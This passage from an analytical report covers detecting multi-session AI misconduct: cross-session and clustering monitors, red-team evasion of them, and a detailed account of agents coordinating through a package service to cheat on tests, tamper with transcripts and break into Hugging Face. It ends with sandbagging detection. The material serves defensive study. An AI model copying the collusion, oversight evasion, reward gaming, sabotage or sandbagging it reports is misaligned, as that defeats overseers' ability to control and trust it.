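The 50-fragment reader did best on the cross-session split, but the limit of 50 doesn't explain why. The longest attack scenario has only 40 messages, so the program never had to merge or drop any for lack of space. If the advantage is real, it came from filtering out unremarkable messages, putting the most unusual ones first, or the prompt. Azarafrooz gave this reader its own prompt and lists that prompt's effect as an open question.

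The difference could also be due to chance. On the cross-session split, the 50-fragment reader and the full-log reader disagreed about eight attacks, and the 50-fragment reader caught seven of them. If the two were equally good, a result at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. The difference in false alarms, 3 against 7 out of 14, is even weaker evidence.

Azarafrooz acknowledges other limits. He built the benchmark and ran the tests alone, on synthetic data, with Claude models as the judges and the rewriter. The prompts were first drafts that he did not systematically try to improve. He asks readers to treat every figure as directional.

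Selection can also discard the evidence. In one attack, a person moved between identities. The full-log reader caught it, but the 50-fragment reader missed it because the messages that revealed the switch no longer looked unusual after rewording. All three readers missed five attacks, including one in which several agents colluded without any open agreement. Selection would probably fail in the payment case too. Removing a duplicate check is ordinary work for a coding agent, so the filter might drop both sessions before any model compared them. Showing messages out of chronological order would also make the second session's explanation harder to check, since whether it was true depends on which deletion came first.

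An overseer who wants to run this reader after every new message also has to consider how often the list changes, because a model can reuse its earlier computation only up to the first item that has moved. In Azarafrooz's test, an average of 44% of the ordered list stayed the same from one scan to the next. He estimates that a list that stayed 95% the same would need roughly a tenth as much processing as one that stayed 50% the same.

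### Summaries and running trackers

A monitor can also summarise the history instead of selecting parts of it. *TRACE* (2026) summarises the whole record, then rereads the original alongside the summary. In one of its case studies, the danger becomes clear only when the reader connects the user's final request to early signs of recruitment, isolation in the middle of the record and psychological harm near the end. Having the summary makes a monitor more likely to recognise the early signs on the second reading.

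Going back to the original sessions lets a monitor catch some of the summary's omissions, which it couldn't do if it kept only the summary. It can still miss others, because the second reading will probably concentrate on whatever the summary emphasised. A summary of the shop's first session, for example, might say "removed duplicate code" and leave out that the code was a payment check. The monitor also has to process the full history every time, so this approach suits a short list of related sessions better than a large archive.

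A monitor can also track suspicious signs as they accumulate, as Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) did in the study of staged code sabotage mentioned earlier. The share of gradual attacks missed fell from 93% with the weakest standard monitor alone to 47% with a group of four monitors that included the tracker, so the tracker may not account for the whole improvement.

### Finding related sessions in heavy traffic

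All of these methods start with a list of related sessions. A company with thousands of users often has no such list, especially if one person is dividing a task between several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that puts the list together as requests arrive. It handles each request as follows:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor, which sees only the current conversation, gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
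2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns the conversation so far into a vector $e_t$.
3. **Assign.** The system compares $e_t$ with the centers $c_j$ of its existing clusters, which are groups of similar conversations. It picks the cluster with the highest $\langle e_t, c_j \rangle$, the product that measures similarity, and updates that cluster's center. If even the best match falls below a threshold, the conversation starts a new cluster.
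4. **Accumulate.** The cluster stores the conversation with its score, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by suspicion.
5. **Escalate.** A second monitor reads the current request together with the most suspicious earlier entries in its cluster, and decides whether to refuse the request. This happens only if the request is fairly suspicious itself or the cluster has gathered enough evidence.

The test for "enough evidence" adds up the $k$ highest scores in the cluster and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The cluster must also contain $k$ earlier conversations above a minimum score. As an invented example, suppose $k = 3$ and the threshold is 1.5. Scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1.6 and trigger a review, although none of the three would attract attention by itself.

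Clustering makes the search practical. The larger of the paper's two tests has 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, which form about 377 million pairs. Matching each new conversation against the cluster centers takes far fewer comparisons, and each one compares vectors without using a language model. Brown and colleagues report negligible extra delay for about 99% of the traffic, while the rest has to wait for the second monitor.

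Like the tests in the previous section, this method adds up suspicion over several sessions, but it uses the total only to decide whether a model should read them together. That model is told to treat scores as hints and to give evidence from several sessions more weight than repetition within one. This rule makes sense for catching someone using many accounts, but it doesn't protect honest security testers from false alarms, because they look suspicious in session after session.

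### What a 1.47% false positive rate means

Brown and colleagues mixed attacks on practice cybersecurity tasks into harmless records of coding agents and web conversations. They used GPT-4.1 mini both for the standard monitor and for the one that reads across sessions. A false positive in this test is a harmless conversation in which the system refused at least one request. The last column applies the reported rates to 272 harmful conversations mixed with 2,720 or 27,200 harmless ones:

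| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | False positive rate | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% | 74 |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 64–84 |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% | 400 |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% | 400 |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% | 2,451 |
| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% | 1,170 |

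At a false positive rate of 1.47%, both monitors interrupt about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, and the clusters raise recall from 55% to 65.8%. If the 272 harmful conversations made up 50 campaigns, one for each attack task, the clusters would raise the number of campaigns caught from 27 or 28 to about 33. The monitor with clusters would then interrupt about 12 harmless conversations for each campaign it caught.

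The advantage is larger for an overseer who wants high recall. With clusters, catching 85% of campaigns means 1,170 refusals in harmless conversations, less than half the 2,451 without clusters. Even then, about one harmless conversation in 23 gets a refusal, which many customers would find hard to accept.

The fall from 81–87% recall in light traffic to 65.8% in heavy traffic partly reflects a stricter setting. At similar recall, the false positive rate rises from around 3% to 4.3% in heavy traffic. One reason may be that the three highest of 1,000 harmless scores will usually add up to more than the three highest of 100, so a crowded cluster reaches the threshold more easily. Harmless conversations can also push the relevant ones out of the short list that the second monitor reads. Brown and colleagues expect the system's advantage to narrow as harmless traffic becomes very large.

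Real traffic probably contains far less than one harmful conversation per hundred, which makes the base-rate problem worse. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a 1.47% false positive rate would mean refusing about 1,470 harmless conversations for every harmful one in the traffic.

The definition of recall is also generous, because a campaign counts as caught once the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if earlier ones succeeded. Brown and colleagues therefore also count the harmful steps before detection. For a missed campaign, they use its full length. On their measure of the slowest cases in heavy traffic, clustering cut the count from 37.2 steps to 25.4. Part of this improvement comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching them sooner, since the standard monitor had 68.3% recall and the clustered one had 85.0%.

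The false positive rate may also be higher in some workplaces than measured, because the harmless records came mostly from ordinary software work. The refusal policy treated practice hacking tasks as forbidden, so a company with many security researchers among its customers would probably see more false alarms.

### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. This is a harder test than most monitors get, although Brown and colleagues used the results to improve the system.

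The exercise exposed two weaknesses. Related requests could end up in neighboring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a cluster for too long and cause false alarms later. The final version looks at a set of nearby clusters instead of one, removes duplicates, and shows the second monitor only the most suspicious entries.

The monitor also caught people who tried variants of the same request across many sessions under different identities, rather than dividing up a task. Clustering grouped their failed attempts together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then leveled off, so evidence from other sessions helped in a way that reading more of the current session did not.

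A monitor that reads many sessions also reads any text written to manipulate it. Some participants planted text meant to influence the second monitor's verdict, and the system caught 528 of those 644 sessions (82%). Azarafrooz describes a related danger in full logs, where messages that are harmless in their own sessions can form an instruction to the monitor once they are joined. Some of his scenarios end with a message claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised drill, and the benchmark counts it as a miss if the monitor withdraws its alarm. Such a claim should be checked against records that the person being monitored can't write to.

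### From human attackers to an agent acting alone

Much of this should also apply to an agent following its own plan rather than a human attacker's. A monitor that overlooks an action after 800,000 tokens of ordinary work will overlook it whoever caused it. Dilution, rival statements and crowded clusters are problems in both cases too. The sequence of low-compute scoring, grouping, accumulation and occasional close reading doesn't depend on a human attacker either.

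Brown and colleagues' way of clustering related sessions transfers less well to agents. It relies on the pieces of a divided task sharing traces of their common goal, even when the attacker disguises them. An attacker chooses every request to reach that goal, but an agent with a plan mostly works on whatever its users assign. The agent might weaken a backup script in one session and edit an access list in another, for two users with unrelated projects, and nothing in the wording would put those sessions in the same cluster. A company's honest coding sessions may also all resemble one another, and an overseer learns very little from a cluster of 5,000 requests to tidy up code.

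An operator that keeps good records of its own agents could group sessions by shared notes and files instead of by wording, and leave the accumulation and review steps unchanged. Grouping by wording would still be useful for finding connections that the records don't show.

However, suspicion scores may be a poor trigger for review. A person dividing up a forbidden task has to ask for each piece, and in these tests the pieces usually looked at least a little suspicious. The two payment sessions would probably be grouped in the same cluster, but both would score close to zero, so the second monitor would not be prompted to read them.

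False alarms also have different consequences depending on whether the operator suspects a customer or its own agent. Immediately refusing a customer's request protects outsiders if the customer is an attacker, but it interrupts someone who may have done nothing wrong. When an operator suspects its own agent, it can often hold a change for an hour while another model or a staff member reviews it. The operator can therefore tolerate more false alarms on changes that are easy to delay, provided the reviewers can keep up.

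The shop would do better to trigger reviews based on what a session changes. Whenever an agent edits payment code, the system could retrieve the earlier sessions that changed the same code or produced the notes the agent had read, and give them to the monitor along with the rule that every payment must pass a check. Xu's models did best under similar conditions, with a short record, the right transcripts and a stated rule. Reviewing only payment changes would also cost the shop very little, but it would miss a plan that caused damage elsewhere.

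## Detecting instances that coordinate through a shared store

When instances work together through a shared store, the overseer can look for contact between them as well as for the harm they cause. The best-documented case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were cheating on tests, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators reported a long-term hostile plan. The case is therefore good evidence about how people respond to signs of coordination, but weaker evidence about agents that try hard to hide their coordination.

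### A package service that became a message board

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in isolated environments without open internet access. To let them install software, it ran an internal package service that all of them could reach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent first wrote a stray file there on April 20. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file for its task left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own.

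OpenAI had given the agents a shared login with write access to the service, so they could do this without breaking into anything. They later exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet and gain administrator rights, partly by using what they had learned from each other's notes.

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
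| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI describes none |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning of the internal network | Security responders | They traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 4–5 | The service failed under heavy agent traffic, and an investigation found an administrator-level break-in | Incident responders | They took the service offline, revoked logins, blocked the known routes and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on July 7 |
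| July 8 | Agents set up a new board on the rebuilt service | Nobody, on OpenAI's account | None |
| July 11–13 | The intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It cut off the agents' access and announced the incident on July 16 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual identity-related requests inside OpenAI | Security responders | They began stopping the runs the same day and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

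The last alert came 90 days after the first stray file and 68 days after the first message. Agents had by then broken into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that activity triggered the alert, which wasn't about Hugging Face either. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face, and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and notes that OpenAI didn't know about the breach for a week.

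The response to the July outage was technically competent but missed the problem. Responders repaired the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and removed the shared login from new runs. But the leaders responsible for incident response either didn't yet know about the message board or didn't see why it mattered, and they treated the episode as a break-in. The rebuilt service still let one agent leave text where another could find it, and agents were using it that way within a day of the tests restarting.

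### How the agents divided the work

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The board's users were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, but their number grew quickly, and 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message.

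The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Some of its tasks are impossible. Within hours, the agents on the board had found a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had set up no such check. Most of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn how this imagined scorer worked and fool it.

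One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began handing out jobs. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the recipients passed parts of the work on to other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received assignments that originated with it. Agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, but sometimes ignored these conventions.

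Some agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could end their runs. One agent that agreed reasoned that its own chances were already close to zero. A monitor that reads only a single agent's transcript might mistake such an experiment for a clumsy error in a failed run, because the benefit went to other agents.

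The attack also spread through the board. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours beforehand joined in. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one explained its decision to continue with "task impossible, peers doing it". Few held back on ethical grounds. The investigators searched every transcript for agents that considered reporting the misconduct to a person and found between three and six, none of which reported it.

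### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, plus a copy of the main board. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to quoting thirty excerpts of reasoning. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

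Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents missed much of the data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception by the agents that read the transcripts but can't rule it out.

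The counts of agents and messages are probably the most reliable findings, since they come largely from records in the store. The classifications of motive are less reliable. For example, in a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, the AI readers labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer, but the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, had been altered so that a recorded command or result was false. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests by agents hoping to deceive the scorer. Their search missed at least one case they knew of, and would have been more likely to miss subtle ones. However, OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log from the transcripts OpenAI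 handed over, but neither report establishes whether they did.

The 7% applies only to agents that had used the board, not to agents in general, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for mentions of the board. The investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, and almost all of its evidence dates from July 7 or later. Its scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's plans to improve them.

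### Would ordinary monitoring have been enough?

Although the incident involved over a thousand sessions and a shared store, many of the individual transcripts stated the misconduct openly. A monitor with access to an agent's reasoning could easily have flagged a remark such as "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." On this reading, the problem was that OpenAI wasn't running such monitors where they were needed, rather than that per-transcript monitoring had failed. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding, and it ran the hacking tests without the safeguards that protect its products.

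OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, and gives three grounds for this:

- Its classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. But ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so these classifiers would presumably flag honest attempts as well. They would have blocked the test without separating misconduct from the assigned work.
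- With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. This is evidence about prevention. It doesn't show that a monitor would have noticed the attacks that remained.
- A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is the most relevant result, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or a false positive rate.

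OpenAI calls the second and third results preliminary, and it ran both experiments after the incident. The second result also depends on the instructions used for comparison, and Forlini points out that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI makes a similar claim for its expanded monitoring of agents' reasoning, in line with the replay described earlier.

Monitors that read one transcript at a time may still have been part of the problem. The early notes were harmless requests for missing files. Later, a single transcript might show one agent looking for a way to cheat, which OpenAI describes as common in training and tests. A reviewer who saw only that transcript could reasonably give it a low priority. To see that hundreds of agents were sharing tools, credentials and assignments, the reviewer would have needed the records of many sessions or the store itself.

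In a run on July 19, for example, agents based on a different model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator rights. A monitor reading one of their transcripts could have seen the misuse of a key. But somebody had to look at the store's history to learn that the key came from the earlier break-in and that other material from the break-in might still be in the store.

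The first reading explains more of what went wrong. For most of the period, almost any competent monitor of the agents' reasoning would have found something alarming. A cross-session monitor would not have been enough by itself, because the responders on June 27 already knew that agents were using a message board and still let the run continue. They had traced a hacking-related alert to a hacking test, which probably made the alert look less serious than it was. The second reading matters more for future cases, in which agents may be less open in their reasoning.

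Critics of OpenAI's report object most strongly to the conduct of staff who saw the board but neither stopped the runs nor told senior people. They also object to the report's description of the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. They argue that these causes reinforce one another, since an agent that can't solve its task and won't give up has a strong reason to look for help. They add that guardrails that suppress the behavior in a product don't remove the model's tendency toward it. OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have led to an earlier response, and plans to change both training and monitoring.

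The critics seem right about the causes. According to OpenAI's own figures, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. People who run such tests will sometimes include broken tasks by accident, so this combination of causes is likely to recur.

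### Posts on a public wiki

In September 2026, outside researchers reported finding about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites, mostly on a little-used German-language wiki. According to the public record, the agents began posting lists of links there on May 24. From June 16 they wrote to each other in large numbers, sharing answers to timed research questions and ways around network restrictions, and made about 13,000 edits in a week. They used more than 3,700 different names, some of which referred to OpenAI. About 98.5% of the edits on the main wiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI's offices first appeared on June 21, and the agents' posts stopped almost completely the next day.

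The researchers infer that these were OpenAI's own agents, running inside the company, and that staff probably intervened after finding the posts. The names are weak evidence, since an agent can call itself anything. The network records are stronger evidence because, soon after an edit from the cloud service, the same page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for its web-reading tool. An outside customer running OpenAI's models could have produced some of these traces, but the researchers think six weeks of activity on this scale would have been an odd and expensive project for one. The timing suggests that OpenAI intervened but doesn't prove it.

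They couldn't see the agents' reasoning or instructions, so they don't know whether the agents were being trained or tested. They believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If they are right about the office visits, some people at OpenAI had seen agents coordinating on a public site several days before June 27, when on-call staff decided to let the other group's run continue.

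The main difference for an overseer is that the wiki belonged to somebody else. The agents were apparently meant to have read-only access to the web, so a list of stores based on their official permissions would have omitted the wiki. The operator can still monitor its own network gateway, which carries all the agents' web traffic. If many unrelated sessions send data to the same obscure page and other sessions then read it, the operator has reason to treat the page as a shared store.

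The tasks also made sharing worthwhile. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so they could save work by reusing those answers. Giving each agent different questions would have removed much of this benefit, but it would also have made their scores harder to compare.

### Watching the store as well as the agents

Monitors should first check whether agents are using the store for its intended purpose. If the store is a package service, agents should only download software from it, so any file an agent writes there that matches no known package deserves attention, regardless of its contents. This check could have raised an alarm on April 20, three weeks before the first message.

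By July 20, the part of the package service that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. Roughly 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. After a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues thought fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. Even a crude daily count of unexpected entries would have shown that something was badly wrong.

The next signal is a write that another instance reads. Let $W_i$ be the set of entries that instance $i$ created, and $R_j$ the set that instance $j$ read. The monitor links two different instances whenever

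$$W_i \cap R_j \neq \varnothing,$$

and follows the size of the largest linked group. If OpenAI had set the alarm at ten linked instances that were supposed to be isolated, it would probably have gone off within the first few hours of the July board. The monitor doesn't have to understand the messages to do this, which is useful because the agents' messages were terse and hard to interpret out of context. It does need a log of reads, and that log has to cover names, labels and lists of contents as well as the text inside files.

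Reading the messages can then show how serious the contact is. The investigators identified about 63,000 messages on the board, not counting files. At Apollo Research's lower price of about 4 cents per judgment, a monitor could have judged each message once for about $2,500. The most useful things to look for are assignments, requests addressed to other instances, shared credentials and discussion of how to get past a monitor or grader. A monitor that reads the store would also see messages from agents whose transcripts nobody has kept.

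Linking instances that read each other's notes is less useful when the store is meant for sharing. Agents are supposed to read each other's entries in a team's project notes, so every instance would soon belong to one linked group. The monitor would have to look for more specific patterns, such as notes passing between sessions with unrelated tasks, or several sessions reading the same note and then changing related safeguards. If two copies of the online shop's agent used the project notes to divide up the deletion of the payment checks, their contact would look like normal teamwork. The monitor would have to examine the notes together with both code changes to detect the problem.

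Agents can also move to another store. Wijk and colleagues found agents passing files through outside services and through Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through the package service. An overseer who finds one channel should therefore look for others in the transcripts of the agents that used it.

### Separate logins and separate views

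OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs after the July outage, but investigators still had to work out which agents had written which messages on the July board. They matched messages to the transcripts in which agents wrote them and reconstructed the times of individual actions, which the transcripts didn't record. They could trace nearly every message they tried, but this required a large amount of computing and a fairly complete set of transcripts. If the service had recorded every write under a separate login for each instance, they could have simply looked up who wrote each message.

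The names that agents choose for themselves don't reliably identify them. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Separate logins help an overseer identify which agent sent a message, but they don't stop agents from communicating. After the July rebuild, agents could still exchange messages with only the permissions they needed to install software, because they could see traces of each other's activity. A stronger measure is to give each run its own view of the service, so that it sees the approved packages but nothing that another run has added. This is less efficient because runs can no longer reuse each other's downloads unless a trusted process approves them first.

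### Deciding in advance who may stop a run

OpenAI's staff received warnings in May, June and early July. What they lacked was a rule about what agents' use of an unauthorised channel should lead to, and who had to hear about it. For runs that are supposed to be isolated, the case suggests rules along these lines:

| Signal | Default response |
|---|---|
| An agent writes something unrelated to the store's purpose | Keep a copy and tell the person running the test |
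| Another instance reads it | Page someone with the authority to stop both runs |
| Instances exchange credentials or ways around a restriction | Stop every run that uses the store, then investigate |
| The channel reappears after a fix | Keep the runs stopped until a named senior person approves a restart |

Under the third rule, the runs would have stopped by June 27, provided responders had read the messages. Shared lab equipment and tight schedules make people reluctant to stop a large experiment, so it helps to decide beforehand that the experiment will stop unless the person on call can justify continuing.

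How quickly staff respond to an alert also matters. On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine underneath the package service. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Had responders met both limits on July 19, they would have stopped the runs before either event.

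OpenAI's plan also includes:

- monitoring the reasoning and actions of frontier models in training and in tests, with the eventual aim of covering every workload in which a model has tools;
- round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts, with responders able to end an experiment themselves;
- tools to halt all runs of a given test or type of agent at once, and possibly to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page;
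- decoys and additional sensors that detect attempts to get around network restrictions;
- escalation rules that name unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs as a trigger.

The last item comes closest to addressing the problem in this case. Most of the others would improve alerts about individual runs, and OpenAI doesn't describe a monitor that links instances through what they write and read. Without such links, an attack by 700 agents could produce 700 separate alerts. Grouping alerts by shared store would give responders one incident and an early idea of its size.

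Later evidence on how OpenAI's monitoring has developed is mixed. The investigating agent that NDTV Profit described in October is a step towards joining sessions, but the misjudged network requests that Mediafax reported in September show that judgment is still weak. Proper tests of the monitor are needed to establish how well the alerts work in general.

Operators still have work to do after stopping the agents. On July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 parts of the package service that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They thought they had shut down the research model that led the attack by July 23, but on July 29 they found another version from the same family still running. An operator needs a list of every running copy of a model before an emergency, and a way to preserve the store as evidence before cleaning it. The operator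 should also replace any credential that has appeared in the store, even if nobody seems to have used it.

### Checking whether the model kept the habit

Wiping a message board doesn't remove what a model learned while using it. OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack while agents could reach the first board and, through the package service, the internet. OpenAI later reviewed part of that training and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. The model had sometimes received a reward after behaving this way, which would have reinforced the behaviour.

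OpenAI thinks the habit began as a side effect of teaching models to cooperate through an official tool. That is plausible and fits how quickly agents rebuilt the board in July. But those agents also had impossible tasks and a service that still allowed messages, so a model without the habit might have done the same. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same tasks and a writable store to versions of the model from before and after the episode, then comparing how often they use the store to communicate.

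Such a test has to distinguish starting a board from joining one. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an isolated agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the first message. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%.$$

If one agent in 10,000 would start coordinating by leaving a message in the shared store, a test of 100 agents would have only about a 1% chance of catching one that does, and the developer would need around 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Agents that would join in are much easier to detect. If half of all agents would answer a message they came across, ten runs with a planted message would almost certainly produce at least one reply.

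The developer should plant messages in several kinds of store, because a model trained to ignore notes in a package service may still respond to one in a shared folder or on a web page. It should also test models derived from the affected one. OpenAI stopped training and running such models on July 25, but a model's behavior can also spread in less obvious ways, such as when developers train another model on its output. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether that could have happened here.

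## Detecting deliberate underperformance over many sessions

The agents on OpenAI's message board left behind files, assignments and credentials, but an agent that deliberately underperforms may leave only results slightly worse than it could have produced.

In most of the experiments described here, researchers told or trained a model to underperform. The evidence about memory comes from honest agents.

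### Why the transcript is not enough

Sabotage usually involves an act that a monitor can find, such as deleting a check or corrupting a file. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. This was a fairly easy case because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

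Recognising sandbagging also requires knowing how well the agent could have done. *Think Fast* (2026) includes instructions for a sandbagging monitor that reads the agent's whole trajectory and test score, then rates from 0 to 100 how likely the agent is to have held back. But neither the trajectory nor the score shows the agent's full ability, so the monitor has to guess it.

Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025) tested whether Claude models could deliberately underperform without attracting suspicion. Researchers gave the models 16 machine-learning tasks, with 5 to 20 runs each, and told some of them to sandbag. After seeing one successful example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost a model generation's improvement, performing no better than an ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet while looking no more suspicious. Monitors reading the transcripts had very low recall. The models are now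 old, and some versions of the test hid the agent's planning from the monitor. Anthropic thought people would still have noticed the sandbagging, and pointed out that an overseer comparing transcripts could catch an agent that underperformed inconsistently on similar tasks.

### What memory changes

If an agent has no memory, an overseer can run a task 20 times and treat the results as 20 independent samples of its ability. An agent with memory can save a note in an early session and read it in every later one, so 20 poor results may all have the same cause. If a test starts with an empty memory, the agent may also show an ability that it no longer uses in its daily work.

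Even honest notes can greatly change an agent's performance. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested agents on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Records of earlier attempts raised one model's success on household tasks from 70.4% to 84.4%. A different memory method lowered another model's success on the same tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%. In four settings, keeping the rules an agent had inferred, rather than discarding them after each task, lowered success by 3 to 28 percentage points.

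They suggest that this happens partly because a mistaken rule influences the agent's next attempts, and the agent then infers the same mistake again from the records of those attempts. Their evidence for this cycle is only correlational. If the cycle is real, an honest error could lower performance for a long time and persist even after the original note is deleted.

### Comparing three versions of the memory

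An overseer can test whether memory is responsible by running the agent with its own memory, with none, and with a replacement:

1. Copy the agent's memory store and freeze it, so that test runs can read it but can't change it.
2. Prepare a replacement of similar size and format, for example notes that a trusted model wrote after doing the same earlier work.
3. Choose tasks with checkable answers and sort them into groups of three that match in type and difficulty. Assign one task from each group at random to each version of the memory.
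4. Run every task in a fresh session, with the same model, tools, instructions and time limit.
5. Repeat each task several times, and have someone who doesn't know which memory the agent had score the results.
6. Give the same tasks to other models of roughly similar ability.

The sessions need careful isolation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a benchmark of agents that save users' mistaken claims, runs the first chat and the follow-up as separate sessions in one sandbox, so only saved files can carry information from one to the other.

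A simple model shows what the comparisons measure. Let $a$ be the agent's true success rate without memory, $u$ the amount by which it underperforms whatever its memory contains, $h$ the honest help from its notes, and $d$ the drop that something in those notes causes. If $h'$ is the help from the replacement, and the effects simply add up, the expected success rates are

$$\text{own: } a-u+h-d, \qquad \text{none: } a-u, \qquad \text{replacement: } a-u+h'.$$

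The agent's score with its own memory minus its score with no memory is $h-d$, where $h$ is the honest help from its notes and $d$ is the loss from a plan to underperform. If the notes add 14 points and the plan removes 4, the agent still scores 10 points higher with its memory. An overseer who expected sandbagging to make the agent score lower with memory would miss it.

An agent's score with its own memory minus its score with replacement notes is $(h-h')-d$, where $h$ and $h'$ are how much its own notes and the replacement notes help, and $d$ is the drop from deliberate underperformance. This difference isolates the drop only if both sets of notes are equally helpful, which is hard to arrange. Notes by another instance of the same model would probably be more comparable, but that instance might have written the same plan to underperform into them.

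| Result | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Own memory does worse than none | Something in the notes lowers performance | Whether it is a plan or an honest error |
| Own memory does better than none | The notes help on balance | Whether the agent could have done better still |
| Own memory does worse than the replacement | The contents of these notes matter | Whether the replacement just has better advice |
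| All three do equally well | Memory has little net effect | Whether the agent underperforms regardless of memory |

Suppose the shop's agent finds fewer bugs with its own notes than with the replacement. The notes might contain an instruction to overlook faults in payment code, or they might contain the advice "reviewers prefer short reports, so list only the three worst bugs", which the agent saved in good faith after a complaint. Both would lower the count, but only the first would be evidence of sandbagging. Once the overseer knows that the notes affect the count, they can look for the responsible entry with the removal tests described earlier.

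Comparing memories cannot detect $u$, because it cancels out. Comparing models can help detect it, but models have different strengths. In an auditing game run by AISI and others, a small model scored 97% at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, higher than some much larger models, which could easily have looked as though they were holding back.

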